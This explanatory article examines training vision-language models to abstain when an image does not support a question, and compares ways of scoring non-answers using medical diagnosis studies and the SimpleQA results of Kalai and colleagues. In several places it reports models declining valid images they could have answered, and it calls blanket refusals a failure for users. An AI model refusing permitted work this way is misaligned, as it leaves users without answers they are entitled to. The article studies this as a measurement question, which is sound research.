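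Training can make a model's decision to abstain depend more on the image. In *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) paired each of 3,000 training questions separately with the right image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. They trained models to answer when given the right image and decline when given any of the others. The table compares this method with alternatives for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 500 questions from medicine, documents and other fields.

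| Method | Answered as if a blank or wrong image were valid | Declined a valid image | Right answers on valid images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 45% | 2% | 55% |
| Prompt to abstain | 7% | 38% | 41% |
| First asked if the image supports the question | 1% | 71% | 24% |
| Separate image check | 6% | 26% | 38% |
| Trained model | 6% | 29% | 45% |
| Trained model, adjusted | 10% | 10% | 54% |

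The separate check uses another model, SigLIP, to score how well the image matches the question. It rejects pairs that don't match, so the main model never has to break the one-word format. The check loses more right answers than training does, because it can discard the original model's answers but not improve them.

The adjustment in the last row lowers the probability of the token that begins a refusal. With it, the trained model declined far fewer valid images but gave modestly more unsupported answers. Developers may need such a control, because the training had unpredictable results. On a larger test of 1,000 questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B declined between 3.5 and 25.0 per cent of the valid images across four training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. InternVL3-8B declined 6.2 per cent after one run and 44.3 per cent after another, and its accuracy was 49.6 per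 cent after the first run and 35.9 per cent after the second.

The trained model abstained more often when image quality was poor. Heavy blurring raised the share of valid images that one trained version declined from 29 to 63 per cent, compared with a rise from 10 to 27 per cent for the original model. Errors were hardest to remove when the image was the right type but the wrong one, such as another patient's chest X-ray. Averaged over the four runs, the trained Qwen model still answered as if the image were valid in 24 per cent of such cases, compared with 0.4 per cent for blank images.

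Ahmed and colleagues also tested a short-answer rule, under which the model had to answer directly, give only the letter if the question listed options, and not explain. The original Qwen model's rate of unsupported answers rose from 45 to 90 per cent, and on blank images from 72 to almost 100 per cent. This is direct evidence that such a rule can suppress warnings about missing evidence. The scoring may explain part of the rise on wrong images, but not the rise on blank ones. Replies that described the image actually shown were excused, and a single letter cannot describe an image.

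Under the same rule, a trained version rose only from 14 to 16 per cent. It had learned to break the format when the image did not support the question. The comparison covers only blank and wrong images, so it does not show whether the rule also changed how often the model declined to answer when the image was valid.

In a check of one training run, every refusal used the exact sentence from the training data, so software could recognise a refusal as reliably as a label, even though it breaks the one-word format. Training with one refusal sentence worked about as well as training with two. Training the model to use a single word such as "Unclear" might also work and would let it decline within the one-word rule, but that would need to be tested separately.

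## Scoring answers that leave out uncertainty

A model that has learned to decline gives fewer wrong answers but usually fewer right ones too. To compare it with a model that always answers, an evaluator has to decide how to score a non-answer. That choice also determines whether requiring one-word answers appears to help or harm.

MedGemma's replies about skin cancer in the four-task comparison by McLaughlin and colleagues are a good test case. Its 600 free-form replies contained 190 right answers, 95 wrong ones and 315 non-answers. Its 600 one-word replies contained 349 right answers, 250 wrong ones and one non-answer.

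### Three error rates

An evaluator can turn these counts into an error rate in three ways:

- overall error rate = wrong answers ÷ all cases
- error rate among answers = wrong answers ÷ committed answers
- failure rate = (wrong answers + non-answers) ÷ all cases

| Measure | Free answers | One-word answers |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error rate | 95 ÷ 600 = 16% | 250 ÷ 600 = 42% |
| Error rate among answers | 95 ÷ 285 = 33% | 250 ÷ 599 = 42% |
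| Failure rate | 410 ÷ 600 = 68% | 251 ÷ 600 = 42% |

Free answers look better on the overall error rate and the error rate among answers, but much worse on the failure rate. A clinic can use the overall error rate to estimate how many wrong diagnoses it will receive per 100 images, but a model that never answers has an error rate of zero. The error rate among answers helps a doctor decide how much to trust a diagnosis, but a model can lower it by answering only the easiest images. The failure rate measures how often a system doesn't give a right answer, but it counts "I cannot tell" the same as a missed melanoma.

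If MedGemma had to give an answer in the 315 cases where it gave none, its error rate would stay at the overall error rate of 16 per cent if all the new answers were right, and rise to the failure rate of 68 per cent if all were wrong. Under the one-word rule, its error rate was 42 per cent, halfway between these limits, because the numbers of right and wrong answers rose by nearly equal amounts.

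McLaughlin and colleagues report two versions of the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. One version ignores non-answers, and the other penalises them. Averaged over the six phrasings of the skin cancer question, MedGemma's free answers scored 78 when non-answers were ignored and 34 when they were penalised. Its one-word answers scored 60 on both versions. Which format ranks higher therefore depends on the choice of F1 score, as it does on the choice of error rate.

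In the detailed results, the penalised score equals the score that ignores non-answers multiplied by coverage, the share of images that received a committed answer. For example, on one skin cancer question with lettered options, MedGemma gave a committed answer to 79 per cent of the images and scored 75 on those, so its penalised score was 59. The score that ignores non-answers can be very misleading when coverage is low. On one histopathology question, MedGemma's free answers scored a perfect 100, but the model gave a committed answer to only 2 of the 100 images.

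### The cost of a wrong answer

An evaluator can make the choice explicit by giving each outcome a value. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and a non-answer scores 0. The total is then

score = right answers − k × wrong answers.

For skin cancer, free answers score 190 − 95k and one-word answers score 349 − 250k. The two are equal when

349 − 190 = (250 − 95) × k, so k = 159 ÷ 155 = 1.03.

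If a right answer gets one point and a wrong answer loses k points, one-word answers score higher than free answers when k is below 1.03 and lower when k is above 1.03. When k is zero, only right answers count, so the ranking matches the one by failure rate. As k grows, wrong answers dominate the score, and the ranking approaches the one by overall error rate.

The next table repeats the calculation for MedGemma's other tasks. Its last two columns give the value of k at which each format's score falls to zero. Above that value, a clinic would do better with no answers than with answers in that format.

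| Task | Right answers added by the rule | Wrong answers added | Formats tie at k | Free score reaches zero at k | One-word score reaches zero at k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour | 15 | 32 | 0.47 | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| Histopathology | 162 | 170 | 0.95 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Skin cancer | 159 | 155 | 1.03 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Pneumonia | 158 | 2 | 79 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

On brain tumours, the one-word rule is worthwhile only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than half the reward for a right one. On pneumonia, it seems worthwhile even if the penalty is 78 times the reward, but that figure is close to meaningless. Once the penalty exceeds 2.3 times the reward, the one-word score is below zero, and the comparison is between two formats that are both worse than giving no answers.

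The figure of 79 is also very unstable, because it comes from dividing by 2, the number of extra wrong answers in the one-word format. If the judge model had marked ten wrong one-word answers as right, correcting this would lower the value of k at which the formats tie from 79 to 148 ÷ 12 = 12.3. The same correction for skin cancer would lower it only from 1.03 to 0.90. If MedGemma had given two fewer wrong one-word answers about pneumonia, there would be no tie, and the one-word format would score better at every value of k.

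The pneumonia total also combines questions on which the rule had different effects. On the direct question, it added 72 right answers and 27 wrong ones, so the formats tie when the penalty for a wrong answer is 2.7 times the credit for a right one. On the question of whether the X-ray was normal, it added 21 right and 18 wrong, and they tie at 1.2 times. On the two questions with lettered options combined, it added 6 right answers and removed 6 wrong ones, so one-word answers score higher whatever the penalty for a wrong answer. An evaluator who publishes only "79" leaves out these differences.

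The calculation gives the opposite result for Gemma, because the one-word rule removed 52 right answers and 161 wrong ones across the four tasks. One-word answers therefore score higher when k is above 52 ÷ 161 = 0.32, and their advantage grows with the penalty for a wrong answer.

A single value of k treats all wrong answers alike, although a missed melanoma usually matters more than a false alarm. MedGemma gave 37 wrong one-word answers when asked directly whether an image showed skin cancer, and 39 when it had to choose between the lettered options "Malignant" and "Benign", in that order. The F1 scores show that the mistakes were very different. With the direct question, it missed 10 or 11 of the 50 melanomas and raised 26 or 27 false alarms. With the lettered options, it missed 37 and raised 2. An evaluator should therefore set separate penalties for missed cases and false alarms.

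### The penalty that discourages guessing

The same scoring rule determines when an individual answer is worth giving. If the model's likeliest answer has a probability p of being right, the expected score for giving it is

p × 1 − (1 − p) × k.

A non-answer scores 0, so answering is worthwhile only if this is above zero, which means

p > k ÷ (1 + k).

An evaluator who wants a model to answer only when p exceeds some threshold t can set t = k ÷ (1 + k) and solve for the penalty:

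k = t ÷ (1 − t).

A threshold of 50 per cent requires a penalty of 1, 75 per cent requires 3, and 90 per cent requires 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, as under ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

Long before language models, C. K. Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) set out an optimum rule for when a pattern-recognition system should reject a case instead of classifying it. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2023) credits Chow with the cost model behind this rule, in which a system abstains when the expected cost of its best answer exceeds the cost of abstaining. This is the same as the earlier comparison of harms for an unsure model. Relative to a right answer, a wrong one loses 1 + k points and a non-answer loses 1, which gives the threshold above.

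Chow's rule is optimal only if the probabilities are correct. A model that is right half the time but assigns its answers a probability of 0.95 will keep answering even when the penalty is 9.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), by Adam Kalai and three co-authors, applies the rule to tests of language models. It proposes that each question state the threshold, the penalty and that "I don't know" scores zero. (The paper gives the penalty for a threshold of 75 per cent as 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some school and university entrance examinations, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers similarly.

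Kalai and colleagues argue that an evaluator should state the penalty for wrong answers because no single model can be best at every unstated penalty. A cautious model will outscore a bold one only if the penalty is high enough. If the prompt includes the penalty, one model can adapt to each value and do well at all of them. The evaluator can then raise the confidence threshold for answering step by step and check whether the model gives fewer wrong answers.

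This proposal can work with a one-word rule if the model has a word for abstaining. An evaluator could ask for "Yes", "No" or "Unclear" and explain how it would score each. If the only options are "Yes" and "No", a penalty can only change which one the model should choose. For example, if a missed pneumonia is penalised nine times as heavily as a false alarm, the best reply is "Yes" whenever the probability of pneumonia is above 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 per cent.

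### Tests and criticisms of stated penalties

A later version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, was published in 2026 and includes experiments with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions without images. Two OpenAI models show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | Non-answers |
|---|---|---|---|
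| o4-mini, ordinary prompt | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary prompt | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

With the ordinary prompt, o4-mini was more accurate than GPT-5-mini but gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. By the calculation used for MedGemma, GPT-5-mini scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer exceeds 4.6 ÷ 56.0 = 0.08. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was slightly more accurate. Its lower accuracy with the ordinary prompt was therefore due to declining more questions, not to being less able to answer them.

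The researchers also tested four models with and without the scoring rule in the prompt. With a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised Grok 4's average score per question from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The gains for Claude Opus 4.5 (0.07 to 0.14) and Gemini 3 Pro (0.43 to 0.46) were smaller. These models can therefore adjust to a stated penalty, at least on text questions.

However, the models did not adjust enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four had negative scores, so each would have done better by never answering. The researchers call this strong overconfidence. Changing the scoring rule therefore does not by itself make a model good at recognizing when it is wrong.

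Grading on accuracy alone can discourage developers from reducing errors. In one simple safeguard, the model answered each question twice and abstained if the answers disagreed. Without a stated scoring rule, this lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised the score from 0.46 to 0.55.

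A post on Russ Abbott's blog, *"Why language models hallucinate" — according to OpenAI*, objects that penalising confident errors is inconsistent with the purpose of language models, because developers train them to produce fluent text, not to separate valid statements from invalid ones. This describes the first stage of training fairly well, but developers also train models further on tasks with right and wrong answers. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a moderate reward for "I don't know" at that stage significantly reduced wrong answers without severely reducing performance, particularly in larger models. *I-CALM* (2026) builds on the same argument but encourages abstention without changing the model's parameters. A clinic still needs to know how often a model will make harmful errors, whatever its developers intended.

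A more serious limitation, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, is that users rarely state a threshold. A doctor who asks "Does this image contain pneumonia?" does not add that a wrong answer loses nine points. A model could learn to abstain appropriately when the prompt states a penalty but still guess when it does not. Evaluators therefore need to test the prompt people will use as well as one that states a penalty.

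The scheme also has no rule for scoring hedged answers such as "probably pneumonia", which could count as an answer, an abstention or something in between. Kalai and colleagues call the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a "false trichotomy", although they consider it better than a division into right and wrong alone.

### Inconclusive results in diagnostic medicine

Researchers who evaluate medical tests have faced the same problem for decades, because scans and laboratory tests can also be inconclusive. Stahlmann, Reitsma and Zapf (2023) reviewed methods for handling such results in *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies*. They distinguish uninterpretable results, such as a scan of poor quality, from intermediate ones, which lie between clearly positive and clearly negative. Some intermediate results are "indeterminate", meaning they do not change the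 probability of disease.

The simplest method is to leave out inconclusive results, but this usually makes a test look better than it is because only the clear cases remain. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021), in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, recommend a table with three rows for positive, inconclusive and negative results and two columns for patients with and without the disease. They also recommend the "intention-to-diagnose" rule, which counts an inconclusive result as a false negative if the patient has the disease and as a false positive if not. Like the failure rate, this rule counts every inconclusive result as an error.

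The choice of method can matter even for an excellent test. Pavlou and colleagues describe an analysis of CT studies of the heart's arteries, where calcium deposits can make parts of the image unreadable. The AUROC was 0.93 under the intention-to-diagnose rule and between 0.96 and 0.99 under the other methods.

Soccio, Di Napoli and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Meet Gynecologic Ultrasound*, applied the rule to ChatGPT running GPT-5. They asked it whether each of 300 growths in or near the ovary was benign or malignant, and checked its answers against laboratory examination after surgery. The prompt gave an expert's description of each growth's structure, size and blood flow in standard terms, but did not include the ultrasound images. The three-by-two table lists 27 replies as inconclusive because they did not explicitly call the growth benign or malignant.

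| ChatGPT's reply | Growth was malignant | Growth was benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malignant | 112 | 24 |
| Inconclusive | 14 | 13 |
| Benign | 29 | 108 |

Sensitivity is the share of malignant growths that a method identifies. Under the intention-to-diagnose rule, ChatGPT's sensitivity was 112 ÷ 155 = 72.3 per cent. Without the inconclusive replies, it was 112 ÷ 141 = 79.4 per cent.

Soccio and colleagues also tried a prompt that added the result of a blood test, CA125, and compared ChatGPT with three other methods. The Simple Rules are a checklist of ultrasound features, and ADNEX is a statistical model. The last three columns show the error rates defined earlier, calculated from the published counts.

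| Method | Right | Wrong | Inconclusive | Overall error rate | Error rate among answers | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's judgement | 262 | 38 | 0 | 12.7% | 12.7% | 12.7% |
| Simple Rules | 200 | 26 | 74 | 8.7% | 11.5% | 33.3% |
| ADNEX | 224 | 76 | 0 | 25.3% | 25.3% | 25.3% |
| ChatGPT | 220 | 53 | 27 | 17.7% | 19.4% | 26.7% |
| ChatGPT with CA125 | 224 | 63 | 13 | 21.0% | 22.0% | 25.3% |

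The Simple Rules have the lowest overall error rate of the five methods and the highest failure rate. Adding the blood test to ChatGPT's prompt had an effect similar to that of the one-word rule on MedGemma, but much smaller. It produced 14 fewer inconclusive replies, 4 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones. The failure rate improved slightly, but both other error rates got worse. The extra information helps only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than 4 ÷ 10 = 0.4 times the credit for a right one. Soccio and colleagues asked about each growth only once with each prompt, so differences this small could be due to chance.

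The three-by-two table also reveals whether an inconclusive result is informative. The likelihood ratio compares how common the result is in the two groups of patients:

likelihood ratio = share of malignant growths with the result ÷ share of benign growths with the result.

The likelihood ratio for an inconclusive result is the share of malignant growths that received it divided by the share of benign growths that did. For ChatGPT's inconclusive replies without the blood test, the ratio is (14 ÷ 155) ÷ (13 ÷ 145) = 1.0. These replies were indeterminate in the strict sense, because they left the probability of cancer unchanged. For the Simple Rules checklist, the ratio is (51 ÷ 155) ÷ (23 ÷ 145) = 2.1. A growth that the checklist could not classify was more likely than average to be malignant, so a doctor should treat that result as a warning. The ratio cannot be calculated for MedGemma,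 because the published counts do not separate non-answers on diseased images from those on healthy ones.

### When it is unfair to count a non-answer as wrong

The intention-to-diagnose rule is deliberately pessimistic, and Stahlmann and colleagues cite research in which it substantially biased estimates of accuracy. In the ultrasound results, the rule counts ChatGPT's 14 inconclusive replies on malignant growths as missed cancers and its 13 on benign growths as false diagnoses of cancer. A doctor who treated all 27 patients the same way could not make both sets of mistakes, because operating on everyone would catch the 14 cancers and sending everyone home would spare the other 13 patients an operation.

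The fairest way to score a non-answer depends on what the clinic does next, and the choice makes a large difference for the Simple Rules. Counting all 74 unclassified growths as errors gives an accuracy of 66.7 per cent. Treating them all as malignant would give 83.7 per cent. If the clinic instead sent those 74 patients to an expert, the errors would be the checklist's 26 plus any that the expert made.

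Counting a non-answer as wrong is unfair if the image cannot support an answer. A model that replies "Unclear" to a blank image has given the best possible reply and should get full credit. A non-answer also deserves full credit if the list of permitted diagnoses omits the patient's disease. Evaluators can identify these cases by having experts label the images under the same conditions, with "cannot tell" among their options. It is also unfair to tell a model to abstain when unsure and then mark every abstention as an error.

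The failure rate is a fairer measure when the image is clear and nobody else will provide an answer. McLaughlin and colleagues chose X-rays whose labels left little doubt, so a competent reader should have been able to judge most of them. A blanket refusal to interpret medical images is also a failure for the user, even if the developer intended it.

Leaving non-answers out of the score can be just as unfair to a model that attempts the difficult cases. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026) sensibly treats abstention as a decision to be measured, and does not count lower coverage as a failure without also reporting the risk of error.

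### A procedure for comparing answer formats

These methods suggest the following procedure for anyone who wants to know whether a one-word rule makes a model's answers worse:

1. **Use the same images for both formats.** Keep the question, the model and the decoder settings the same, and try several phrasings. Record how the reply changed for each image, not just the totals.
2. **Publish the whole prompt.** Include the permitted labels, any limit on tokens and whether software enforced the format. Readers need this to know whether the model had a permitted way to express doubt.
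3. **Report right answers, wrong answers and non-answers as counts.** Give them separately for images with and without the disease. Readers can then calculate any of the error rates. Stahlmann and colleagues cite a finding that only a third of the diagnostic studies in a set of systematic reviews had adequately reported their inconclusive results.
4. **Separate the kinds of non-answer.** Count refusals, abstentions and evenly balanced hedges individually. Also record how many committed answers contained a hedge, since a one-word rule can remove those hedges without changing coverage.
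5. **Check the judge by hand in both formats.** Kalai and colleagues note that judge models sometimes accept wrong answers when they are long, which would favour free replies. A small check is weak evidence. If a person finds no mistakes in 50 replies, the judge's true error rate could still be almost 6 per cent, or about 35 replies in 600.
6. **State the costs before looking at the results.** Set separate costs for a missed case, a false alarm and a non-answer, and show how the ranking changes over a plausible range. Pavlou and colleagues warn that choosing a threshold after seeing the data can make a test look better than it is, and the same applies to choosing costs.
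7. **Judge overconfidence only where the model could express doubt.** If the prompt permits only "Yes" and "No", a wrong "Yes" is an error, but the missing hedge is a product of the format.

Kalai and colleagues likewise argue that a model cannot be overconfident if the prompt told it to give its best guess regardless. In another of their examples, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply with just the day and month, but only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. This is a fair test of overconfidence because the model was free not to give a date, even though the format was as short as a one-word answer.
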